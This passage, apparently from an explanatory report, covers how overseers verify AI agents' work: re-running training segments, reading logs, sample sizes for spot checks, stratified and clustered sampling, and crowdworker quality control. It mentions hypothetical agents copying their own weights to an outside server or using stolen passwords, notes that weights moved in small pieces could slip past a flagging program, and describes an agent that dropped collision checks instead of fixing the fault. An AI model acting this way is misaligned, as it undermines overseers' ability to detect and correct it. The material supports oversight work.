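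A commitment also does not show that the record is complete. A worker who trained a model 12 times can commit to only 11 of the runs, and a root built from 9,900 transcripts looks just like one built from 10,000. To notice missing records, the overseer needs a count from another source, such as the system that started the agents or the bill for computing time.

Requiring the worker to register each run before it starts can help limit post-hoc selection. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for checking how someone trained a model, in which the trainer first posts a complete plan to a ledger that nobody can alter. The ledger keeps every plan with its verdict, so a rejected attempt cannot disappear. But the trainer may experiment freely before posting a plan, and the ledger doesn't record those experiments. An overseer worried about post-hoc selection would have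 to require the worker to register exploratory runs too.

### Rerunning a few steps

The overseer can test whether a record is true by repeating part of the work, a method called *partial re-execution*. Researchers have developed it furthest for model training, which consists of many small updates to a model's parameters. The trainer saves copies of the model at intermediate points, called checkpoints, and the overseer reruns a few of the stretches between them.

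In SciCheck, the trainer commits to the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the training data by publishing the root of a Merkle tree. A random draw picks the segments to check only after the root is published. The verifier confirms that a chosen segment's data matches the root, loads its first checkpoint, and runs the same updates on the same batches of data. The segment fails if the result is too far from the trainer's last checkpoint for that segment.

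If the trainer fabricated a share *s* of the segments and the verifier checks *k* segments drawn at random, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Each draw misses the fabricated segments with probability 1 − *s*, and all *k* draws have to miss for the trainer to escape detection. Ten checks would catch a trainer who fabricated 20% of the segments about 89% of the time. If the trainer fabricated only 1%, ten checks would catch it less than 10% of the time. The formula holds if a fabricated segment always fails when rerun and the trainer cannot predict the draw.

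Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from statistics about the updates, without rerunning anything. This worked against trainers who tampered heavily with every update. But fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only re-execution caught them.

Rerunning the chosen segments took under 1.5 seconds for each submission, but the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model to learn what honest training looks like. Partial checking therefore saves no compute on a single submission, although a verifier could use the same reference run for several submissions under the same plan.

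*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower overhead for work closer to commercial practice, in which a company pays an outside provider to train an existing open model further. The provider commits to its checkpoints, and a committee reruns randomly chosen intervals. On the language model Qwen3, this added 14.3% to the computation of unchecked training, not counting the initial work of measuring how much honest runs differ. Keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

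### Computations that do not repeat exactly

Honest runs differ because chips round numbers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two Nvidia chips calculate 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. One returns 0.0020 and the other returns 0. The order of addition can also change the answer in the 16-bit format the paper discusses. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot represent. The chip rounds it back to −65,504, so adding 65,504 gives 0.

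Over a long training run, these small differences grow and produce different models. They also prevent a verifier from matching checkpoints by comparing hashes, since two checkpoints that differ only in the last digit of one parameter have unrelated hashes. A verifier can either tolerate small differences or find a way to remove them.

Allowing small differences between records gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. Earlier schemes compared the parameters and accepted anything close enough, and other researchers found ways to forge records that passed. Su and colleagues compare gradients, the values training uses to calculate each update. They set the allowed difference by running honest training on different chips. Fewer than 0.5% of checks on honest training failed when the training settings stayed the same, and at most 1.1% failed when they varied.

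They then tried five kinds of cheating, including skipping data, computing at lower precision and an attack designed to stay within the limit while changing the model's behaviour. None succeeded, though the last one got past each of three earlier methods in at least one test. The system does not claim to detect every deviation. It ignores any that leave the gradients within the limit, and it excludes attacks on the optimiser state, the extra information that a training algorithm carries from one step to the next. It also relies on the provider paying a deposit, which is lost if a check fails. This should deter a company that wants to save on computing but may not deter a saboteur.

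*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences between training runs on different chips. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the final model needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor on a different chip copies those choices and gets exactly the same parameters, so the two can compare Merkle roots of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. This took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal training and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, and the auditor had to repeat the whole run. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

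Badash and colleagues leave the training unchanged. They worked out how several Nvidia chips round and add, and wrote a program that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' in every digit in 100,000 random tests. They have not yet covered other operations that language models need, such as attention, or rerun a whole model.

As of 2026, an overseer can plausibly check the further training of an open model by rerunning parts of it, but none of these four works tests the method on the original training of a leading model. A successful rerun also shows only that the trainer followed the plan, not that the plan was good.

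The overseer could likewise rerun the AI screener on a random few of the 10,000 transcripts. This would expose labels the worker had made up, but if the screener misunderstood a transcript the first time, it may well do so again. The rerun also requires the same model, prompt and settings, and the model may no longer be available. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of the models in The AI Scientist v2 because Anthropic had deprecated it. People's judgements are even harder to repeat, since a contractor who rereads a transcript may remember the first answer or honestly change their mind.

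### Records that nobody reads

One objection to demanding all these records is that nobody will read them. Even METR's investigators left much of their reading to AI agents. A long, unread log may do harm if it makes the work look better supported than it is.

Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what research agents produce and what anyone can check. They ask what a human reviewer at the end of the process sees, which is often only the finished output. They also point out that if the reviewer's verdict is recorded only as "accepted", nobody can later tell a careful review from a rubber stamp.

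An experiment in *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) shows how little the output may reveal. An AI agent wrote code to draw a three-dimensional scene of a house with trees and cars. A person looked at each picture and described what was wrong, without seeing the code. The experiment had three groups of ten runs, each group with more detailed instructions than the last, and no run produced a fully correct scene.

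The clearest failure came from the code that checked whether objects overlapped. It counted the ground as an object, so every position for a tree or car seemed blocked and the program ran out of time. The person saw only that the trees and cars were missing. When they said so, the agent changed the code so that it placed them but no longer checked for collisions with the house. When the person complained about the overlap, the agent went back to checking everything, and the first problem returned. After the researchers added an instruction to leave the ground out of the collision checks, the agent succeeded in all three tests.

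This is good evidence that a reviewer can describe a fault accurately without knowing its cause. It is weaker evidence that logs would have helped, because the researchers gave the decisive hint to the agent and never tested whether the reviewer could have found the problem in a log. They also stopped the unsuccessful groups after two rounds, while the successful tests had up to three. The experiment involved one task, one reviewer and one family of models.

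A reader who has the log may still miss the fault. In their survey, Ding and colleagues cite 2025 research in which leading models identified the step that caused the failure in only about 14% of logs from groups of agents. Today's models may do better. The survey does not measure whether people read long logs or how much they find in them.

The objection is a good reason not to count an unread log as a check, but logs may still be worth collecting because an overseer rarely needs to read one from start to finish. A program can compare the number of runs started with the number reported, or confirm that the code that ran matches the code in the paper. A reader who doubts a particular "clean" label can look up the text the screener received and the reasons it gave.

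Wang and Wang suggest showing reviewers something between the bare output and the full code, such as a summary of the run that highlights timeouts and repeated attempts. With a timeout warning, the reviewer in the drawing task would at least have known that the program had stopped early. The overseer should generate these summaries from the committed logs, since a summary written by the worker could leave out the same things as the worker's report. Reviewers can also briefly record which log entries they opened and what they looked for, so that others can see how much of the log anyone has examined.

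## How many items to check, and which ones

A *spot check* is a close examination of some items to judge the rest. If the developer's staff read 300 of the 10,000 transcripts, what they can conclude depends on how they choose the transcripts and how well they read them. They should choose from those marked "clean", because the most harmful errors would be there. To keep the numbers round, suppose practically all 10,000 have that label.

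### What 299 clean checks rule out

Suppose a share *p* of the "clean" labels is wrong. As with the fabricated training segments, *n* independent random checks all miss the errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so they find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of the labels are wrong, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one error.

To get a sample size, the overseer chooses an error rate *p* to rule out and an acceptable chance of missing it, usually 5%. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For this to be at most 0.05, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is 299 for an error rate of 1%. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 clean checks, and ruling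 out 0.1% takes 2,995.

The size of the archive hardly matters when the sample is a small part of it. The formula, which allows the same transcript to be drawn twice, gives 299 checks. Without repeats, an archive of 10,000 transcripts needs 294 checks, and an archive of a million needs 299.

If the staff read 299 transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that under 1% of the labels are wrong. If 1% or more were wrong, a sample of this size would contain no errors at most 5% of the time. About 100 of the 10,000 labels could still be wrong. One error in 300 checks would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two to about 2.1%.

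A clean sample is much weaker evidence against very rare errors. If only five labels in the archive are wrong, each has a 3% chance of being among the 300 that the staff read. The chance that the staff find at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

### Errors that the checker reads and misses

These figures hold only if a checker who opens a faulty transcript always notices the fault. If checkers notice a fraction *c* of the faults (the catch rate), a random check exposes an error with probability *pc*, and the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *pc*)^*n*. At a catch rate of 50%, the overseer needs 598 clean checks instead of 299 to rule out an error rate of 1%. Staff who read 299 transcripts at that catch rate and found no errors could claim only that under 2% of the labels were wrong.

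Financial auditors distinguish two kinds of risk, which the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, defines in *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample differs from the whole. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, including a procedure that doesn't suit its purpose. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk, so an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement.

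Medical journals have measured how much careful, qualified readers miss by using *planted errors*, mistakes inserted on purpose to see whether a checker notices them. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, including one group that did not know it was in a study. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports had a significant effect on that number.

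*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent everyone the same three papers in turn. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of them. Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

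The number of errors noticed varied widely between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of noticing each error. Some reviewers were evidently much more skilled or thorough than others, so an overseer who relies on one reader risks getting one of the weaker ones.

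At a catch rate of 29%, ruling out an error rate of 1% would take more than 1,000 clean checks. The catch rate may be higher for transcripts. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw in a study may not list the rest, and reviewers who recommended rejection did report more errors. Over 60% of them identified the most commonly noticed error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. An agent's use of a stolen password may also be easier to spot than a flaw in a study's design.

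The overseer can measure how often its readers catch misconduct by planting it in some of its own staff's transcripts, but a small test is imprecise. If the readers catch 12 of 20 planted cases, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, the overseer would need about 830 clean checks.

### Plans for accepting or rejecting a batch

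Staff who find one error in 300 transcripts still have to decide whether the screening is good enough. Manufacturers face this decision with deliveries of parts, and they settle the rule before anyone looks at the sample. In *acceptance sampling*, a plan consists of two numbers: the inspector checks *n* items and accepts the batch if at most *c* are faulty. (This *c* is a count of faults, not a catch rate.)

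NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, explains how to judge such a plan. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance of finding exactly *d* faults in *n* checks is *n*!/(*d*!(*n* − *d*)!) × *p*^*d* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *d*). Adding up these chances for every *d* from 0 to *c*, the most faults the plan allows, gives the chance of accepting the batch. The *operating characteristic curve* plots this chance against *p*. If a plan allows at most three faults in 52 checks, the chance of acceptance is 99.8% when 1% of the items are faulty, 74% when 5% are, and 22% when 10% are.

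To design a plan, the overseer fixes two points on the curve. One sets the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting work that is too poor. The other sets the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting work that is good enough. For the consumer's risk, the overseer needs a *tolerable error rate*, the highest share of faulty items it would accept. Suppose this is 1% for the transcripts. All three plans below have a 5% chance of accepting a screening with 100 wrong labels, but they differ in their chances of accepting better screenings.

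| Plan | Chance of acceptance with 10 wrong labels in 10,000 | With 20 | With 50 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 checks, no errors allowed | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 checks, at most one error | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 checks, at most two errors | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% |

With only 300 readings available, the staff can guard against accepting bad work but not against rejecting good work. Under the 299-check plan, they would reject about a quarter of screenings that had only ten wrong labels. The overseer may accept that if a second screening takes little effort. If it would delay a release by months, the extra 329 readings might be worth doing.

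NIST also works out what happens if the inspector checks every item in each rejected batch and replaces the faulty ones. With the 52-check plan, the average share of faulty items left after inspection peaks at 3.7%, when 6% of items were faulty to begin with. Better batches start with fewer faults, and worse ones usually fail and get the full inspection. For batches of 10,000 with 3% faulty, the inspector checks about 750 items per batch on average, because 7% of the batches fail. The calculation assumes that full inspection finds every fault, which the peer-review experiments give good reason to doubt.

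### Stopping early

A plan gives these guarantees only if the overseer sticks to it. Suppose the staff are following the 299-check plan, find one error, and decide to read another 174 transcripts. If they find no more errors, they accept the screening, as the 473-check plan allows. Bad work then has two ways to pass, so the probability of accepting a screening with 1% wrong labels rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

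A sequential test lets the overseer decide whether to stop after every item without this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. Suppose the overseer wants to tell a screening with 1% wrong labels from one with 0.1%. It starts with a score of 1. Each correct label multiplies the score by 0.99/0.999, because a correct label is slightly less likely if 1% are wrong. Each error multiplies it by 10, because an error is ten times as likely. The overseer accepts the screening if the score falls to 1/20 and rejects it if the score reaches 20. The chance of accepting a screening with 1% wrong labels is then at most 5%, and so is the chance of rejecting one with 0.1%, even though the overseer checks the score after every item.

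If the staff find no errors, they can accept after 332 checks, a little more than the fixed plan needs. Each error adds about 254 checks, and two errors in the first 179 are enough to reject. A screening with 5% wrong labels would usually fail within about 50 checks. A good one, with 0.1% wrong, would take a little over 400 checks on average, while a fixed plan with similar risks takes 628.

Election auditors use a related method to check machine counts against paper ballots. *RiLACS* (2021) describes an audit that draws ballots at random and, after each one, recalculates a range for the true average vote. The ranges form a "confidence sequence", meaning that all of them contain the true value with a probability of at least, for example, 95%. The auditor certifies the result as soon as a whole range lies on the winning side. The auditor can certify a wrong result only if some range excludes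 the true value, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The auditor can keep sampling for extra reassurance without raising this risk.

### Random, stratified and weighted selection

A simple random sample gives every transcript the same chance of selection, whether the agent tidied a spreadsheet or had the passwords to a live system. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 transcripts come from agents with access to live systems. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them. Even if all 15 were labeled correctly, the overseer could not rule out about 90 wrong labels among the 500.

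Stratified sampling divides the items into groups and samples each one separately. If the staff read 200 of the 500 high-access transcripts and 100 of the other 9,500, and found nothing wrong, they could rule out more than five errors in the high-access group, but there could still be up to about 280 in the rest. If they had read 285 of the rest and found nothing wrong, that limit would have been about 100.

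An overseer who samples some groups more heavily than others has to estimate the errors in each group separately, then add them. Suppose the staff check 200 of the 500 high-access transcripts and find four errors, then check 100 of the other 9,500 and find one. At those rates, there would be about ten errors in the first group and 95 in the second, or 105 in total. This is a better estimate than the 167 they would get by applying the combined rate of five in 300 (1.7%) to the whole archive, because high-access transcripts are overrepresented in the sample.

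Financial auditors go further and make each transaction's chance of selection proportional to its reported value. Suppose a company has one invoice for £500,000 and 500 invoices for £1,000 each. A simple random draw picks the large invoice once in 501 times, while a draw weighted by value picks it half the time. The weighting also makes the estimate simple, because the average misstated share of the sampled invoices equals, in expectation, the misstated share of the total reported value.

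*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) combines this weighting with the sequential method from elections. The auditor chooses an acceptable chance of error and a maximum width for the estimated range of the misstated share of the money, then samples until the range is that narrow. The method still works if the auditor changes the selection probabilities along the way, for instance to favor transactions that have begun to seem suspicious.

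An overseer could weight transcripts by the harm a missed case would do, as auditors can weight invoices by their printed value, but someone would have to guess how much harm each transcript represents.

### When the risk flags are wrong

Researchers have tested such guesses directly in clinical trials. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) covers three large cancer trials whose organisers used warning signs to decide which hospitals to visit. The signs included late forms, many unanswered queries about data, and unusually high or low rates of serious side effects. The researchers matched each of 42 flagged hospitals with a similar one that had few or no warning signs, and inspectors visited both.

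The researchers found at least one new major or critical problem at 88% of the flagged hospitals and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger, 86% against 60%, when they excluded failures to renew consent after minor changes to the information given to patients. A review committee had recommended that analysis before anyone saw the results, so it deserves some weight. Still, an organiser who visited only flagged hospitals would have missed major or critical problems at most of the others.

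The comparison was possible only because inspectors also visited hospitals that nobody was worried about. For the same reason, an overseer needs some purely random checks to show whether flagged transcripts are worse than the others. Only random checks can reveal a kind of error nobody thought to flag. They also give every item some chance of being inspected, which matters if workers take more care where they expect a check.

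Organisers often mix the two. *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, a trial protocol, requires monitors to check all records of consent, eligibility, the main outcomes and adverse events, and 20% of everything else. For the transcripts, the staff might read 200 that came from high-access agents or were flagged by a program, and draw the other 100 at random from the whole archive.

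### Checking everything against checking some of it

Researchers have also compared partial checking with checking every entry in clinical trials. In "source data verification", a monitor compares the trial's data with the original medical records. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's costs.

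The best comparison comes from Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or reduced monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked every patient's data in full. Under reduced monitoring, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only 20% to 50% of patients, depending on the trial and on whether the site seemed to have problems. In trials of intermediate risk, they also checked one randomly chosen patient per site in full, to catch systematic errors that the key data might not reveal.

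Independent auditors then went through the records of 1,618 patients without knowing which type of checking each site had used. They found at least one major problem for 64% of patients under full checking and 59% under partial checking. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, full checking had practically no effect. At most, it could have lowered the share of patients with a major problem by 8.2 percentage points. It took 2.7 times as many hours on site as partial checking.

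Monitors reported problems for fewer patients under partial checking, 287 compared with 465 under full checking. Among the patients whose data they checked, the rates were almost the same, 64% under partial checking and 62% under full checking, so the sample gave a fair picture of the whole. Full checking led to few extra corrections because most of the problems, such as a blood test that a doctor forgot to take, could not be fixed afterwards. Brosteanu and colleagues attribute many of the problems to trial rules that were too complicated.

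The one worrying difference was in the reporting of serious adverse events, such as a patient's emergency admission to hospital. Among events that sites had reported late or not at all, auditors found that 31% were still unreported under partial checking, compared with 18% under full checking. The study also excluded high-risk trials, where partial checking would have been nearly as extensive as full checking.

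Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of eight studies, found with moderate certainty that risk-based checking is no worse than extensive checking at preventing major problems. The evidence for most of its other comparisons is of low or very low certainty. In one study, monitors found major or critical problems for 6.4% of participants at sites they visited every year, compared with 3.8% at sites they monitored only remotely. The visits cost about $2 million, and none of the problems that remote monitoring missed seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

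*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of COVID-19 treatments that ran without any source checking during the pandemic. Staff instead filled in a short daily checklist for each patient. A US government funder later asked for the traditional checks, so monitors went back over the records of 333 of the 1,111 patients. The checks cost $6.1 million and changed 1,234 of 340,532 entries (0.36%). The corrections moved nine patients' recovery dates and added two previously unrecorded adverse events, a heart attack and a case of internal bleeding, but did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

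The hospitals and monitors chose which patients to check without a formal rule, so the 0.36% may not hold for the other 778. That figure also includes only the errors that monitors noticed. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on the quality of source checking and found none that measured its accuracy against the truth, so the share of errors it catches is unknown. They suggest that full and partial checking may look alike because the checking is so unreliable.

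These results may also not carry over to transcripts. A trial compares averages across hundreds of patients, and a few scattered mistakes rarely change an average much, but an overseer looking for misconduct may need to find one particular transcript. The closest equivalent in the trials is an unreported adverse event, and full checking did help with those.

### Errors that come in clusters

Errors often share a cause, such as a careless screener or a misleading instruction. Abbasi and colleagues found that the share of wrong entries ranged from zero at some hospitals to 1.2% at others. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British edition of an international standard, says its plans assume that faults occur randomly and independently. When faults don't occur that way, how the overseer draws the sample matters a great deal.

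Suppose 50 screeners each handled 200 of the 10,000 transcripts. One of them marked 100 transcripts "clean" that contained misconduct, and the other 49 made no mistakes. The overall error rate is 1%. The staff could spread their 300 readings in several ways:

- If they pick ten screeners at random and read 30 transcripts from each, they have a 20% chance of picking the bad screener. If they miss that one, they find nothing.
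- If they draw 300 transcripts at random from the whole archive, they have a 95% chance of finding an error. The clustering does no harm.
- If they read six transcripts from every screener, the chance is over 98%, because half of the bad screener's labels are wrong.

Reading many items from each of a few screeners can save time, because a reader who has learned the background to one task can get through similar transcripts faster. But it reduces the *effective sample size*, the number of independent checks that would give as much information. If the staff read *n* items in total, with *m* from each cluster (such as one screener's work), the effective size is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the items in a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different clusters, and 1 if they are all the same.

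In the example, ρ is about 0.49, so 300 readings in groups of 30 give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Most real clusters have a lower ρ. Brosteanu and colleagues planned their study assuming values between 0.033 and 0.09 for patients at the same site, though on limited evidence. At 0.09, 300 readings in groups of 30 would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones.

A random sample of the whole archive avoids this loss if the overseer wants to judge the archive itself, but not if the overseer wants to predict the quality of later work, because a sample from 50 screeners, however large, gives little evidence about how well a 51st will do.

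Clustering can also help the overseer, because once the staff find one wrong label, they can read more transcripts from the same screener or on the same kind of task, where further errors are likely. They should leave those extra readings out of the estimate for the whole archive, or weight them properly, because they chose those transcripts expecting to find errors. A program can also compare all the screeners and pick out anyone whose share of "misconduct" labels is unusually low. Trial organisers compare hospitals in a similar way. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, this kind of central statistical monitoring has improved several indicators of data quality.

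### Rare and serious errors

Sampling works well for common errors. If screeners misread 5% of the transcripts, 59 accurate checks will probably reveal the problem, and the errors they find may show its cause. If five transcripts in the archive record something serious, such as an agent copying its own weights to an outside server, the staff would have to read about 4,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there were only one such transcript, they would have to read 9,500 for the same chance. Reading 300 transcripts gives a 14% chance of finding one of the five, which falls to about 7% if the staff recognize only half of the serious cases they read.

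The overseer also can't make up for this by setting a stricter tolerable error rate. Even one missed case of that kind may be unacceptable, and only a sample nearly as large as the archive could rule it out.

The overseer is more likely to find a bad transcript if it can first narrow down which ones to read. Suppose a program searches all 10,000 logs for large outgoing transfers and flags 600 transcripts, including all five bad ones. Reading a random 300 of those 600 would find at least one of the five about 97% of the time, or 76% of the time at a catch rate of 50%. These odds depend on whether the program searches for the right thing. If it flagged only two of the five, the 97% would fall to about 75%. If the agents had moved the weights in many small pieces, the program might flag none of the five, and the overseer would read 300 transcripts with no chance of finding a bad one.

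## Checking paid workers with known answers, duplicate work and audits

A spot check measures the quality of finished work. When workers are paid, the overseer can also test them as they work, compare their answers, and give them an incentive to be careful.

### Known-answer items

A *known-answer item* is a task whose correct answer the overseer already has, mixed unmarked into a worker's other tasks. Crowdsourcing platforms, which give small tasks to many people online, call these items gold questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of one platform, Figure Eight. New workers took a quiz of ten gold questions. After that, one question in every ten was gold, and workers had to get at least 70% of the gold questions right.

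Most of the known-answer items for the 10,000 transcripts should contain misconduct. If 99% of ordinary transcripts contain none, a screener who marks everything "clean" without reading is right 99% of the time, and known-answer items without misconduct would never catch them.

The overseer needs more test items when good and bad workers are closer in accuracy. Suppose a careful screener recognises 90% of misconduct and one who skims recognises 60%. If each gets ten transcripts known to contain misconduct and must mark at least eight correctly, the careful screener passes 93% of the time and the skimmer 17%. With 20 transcripts and a pass mark of 16, the pass rates are 96% and 5%. Those 20 transcripts are a tenth of the work for a screener who handles 200.

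The overseer may want to correct for workers' biases instead of dismissing anyone. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* for estimates of quantities such as prices, where some people tend to guess high and others low. Each known-answer item helps measure a worker's bias but uses up an answer that could have gone to a real question. If a worker gives *ℓ* answers and *k* of them are to known-answer items, the error in the combined estimates is proportional to (1 + 1/*k*) / (*ℓ* − *k*). This is smallest when *k* is roughly the square root of *ℓ*, or about 13 items for 200 answers. Yes-or-no labels would need a separate calculation.

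Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that known-answer items for preference data should have near-certain answers and look like the other items. They picked comparisons on which a model trained to predict people's preferences was most confident. In a trial with 90 workers, they compared these with obvious tests such as "Please select the first option". Whether a worker passed the ordinary-looking items better predicted how accurately they did the rest of the work.

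*How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good and poor workers on one platform differed very little on easy tasks but significantly on harder ones. Test items with near-certain answers tend to be easy, so they can show that a screener was paying attention. To tell good screeners from poor ones, the overseer also needs some difficult transcripts whose answers its own experts have settled.

### Keeping the answers secret

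Writing good known-answer items is expensive, so overseers tend to reuse a small set. Each ordinary item goes to only a few workers, but the known-answer items keep reappearing, so workers who compare notes can identify them. In simulations based on the logs of a real job, Checco and colleagues found that workers who shared what they saw could skip much of the work (four-fifths of it in some set-ups) and still pass the 70% mark. That assumes every worker takes part; if only a tenth did, they would save almost no time. Using more known-answer items also makes them much harder to recognise.

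The overseer can also keep changing the pool of known-answer items. *SemStyle* (2018), which paid workers to judge image captions, used a platform that never gave the same worker the same known-answer item twice. The study also revised or removed items that workers consistently got wrong, since the official answer might be wrong, and added items on which three workers had agreed. Google's patent *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a similar system that also retires items as they age.

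Each of the 300 transcripts that the overseer's staff read closely becomes a known-answer item for later screeners. This is safer than adding items because workers agree on them, which takes little effort but can turn a common misunderstanding into an official answer.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because workers who never learn which of their answers were wrong cannot improve. *VQA Therapy* (2023), a project on questions about images, reviewed ten random tasks from each of 20 workers and sent them feedback. Twelve workers passed the first review without problems, 18 the second and all 20 the third. An overseer can use some known-answer items openly for training and keep the rest for tests.

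### Duplicate labels and Cohen's kappa

When nobody knows the right answer, the overseer can give the same item to two workers and see whether they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two screeners label the same 100 transcripts:

| | Second screener: misconduct | Second screener: clean |
|---|---|---|
| First screener: misconduct | 5 | 5 |
| First screener: clean | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But each marks 10% as misconduct, so if they had assigned those labels at random they would still have agreed 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

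κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each screener had marked half the transcripts as misconduct, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

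AI laboratories have compared their crowdworkers' judgments with those of their own researchers. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) reports that the two groups agreed on which of two answers was better about 63% of the time on average. If each answer is equally likely to win, that is a kappa of only 0.26. In OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. One researcher's opinion is therefore a poor known answer for this kind of task. The overseer would do better to use comparisons on which several researchers independently agree.

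### Dawid and Skene's method

Kappa shows how much workers disagree but not who is right. A majority vote settles each item, but it gives a careless worker as much say as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the true labels and each worker's error rates together. It works as follows:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
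2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each worker's catch rate and false alarm rate, along with the overall share of misconduct.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item is misconduct, given who said what.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all read the same 1,000 transcripts, of which 200 contain misconduct. Ana catches 95% of it and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent transcripts. Ben and Cal each catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%, and their errors are independent. The overseer knows none of this and sees only their labels:

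| Who marked "misconduct" | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| All three | 69 |
| Ana and one other | 94 |
| Ana alone | 43 |
| Ben and Cal, but not Ana | 11 |
| Ben alone or Cal alone | 146 |
| Nobody | 637 |

By majority vote, 174 transcripts contain misconduct. Ana marked 163 of those, an apparent catch rate of 93.7%. She also marked 43 of the other 826, an apparent false alarm rate of 5.2%. The same calculation gives Ben and Cal each an apparent catch rate of 73% and an apparent false alarm rate of 8.8%.

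The chance that a transcript contains misconduct and only Ana marks it is 0.174 × 0.937 × 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.012. The chance that it is innocent and only Ana marks it is 0.826 × 0.052 × 0.912 × 0.912, or about 0.036. The probability that a transcript marked only by Ana contains misconduct is therefore 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.036), or 25%.

After one round, the method still estimates that Ana is probably wrong about these 43 transcripts, but it no longer treats them as certainly innocent. This lowers her estimated false alarm rate, so her "misconduct" labels count for more in the next round. The estimated probability of misconduct rises with each round until it settles at about 70%, and the method overrules the majority without using any known answers. That estimate is close to the truth, since about 30 of the 43 transcripts do contain misconduct.

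Liu, Steyvers and Ihler cite earlier findings that such estimates of workers' reliability can be almost as good as those calculated from the true labels. They also point out that these estimates assume most workers are right.

### When workers share a mistake

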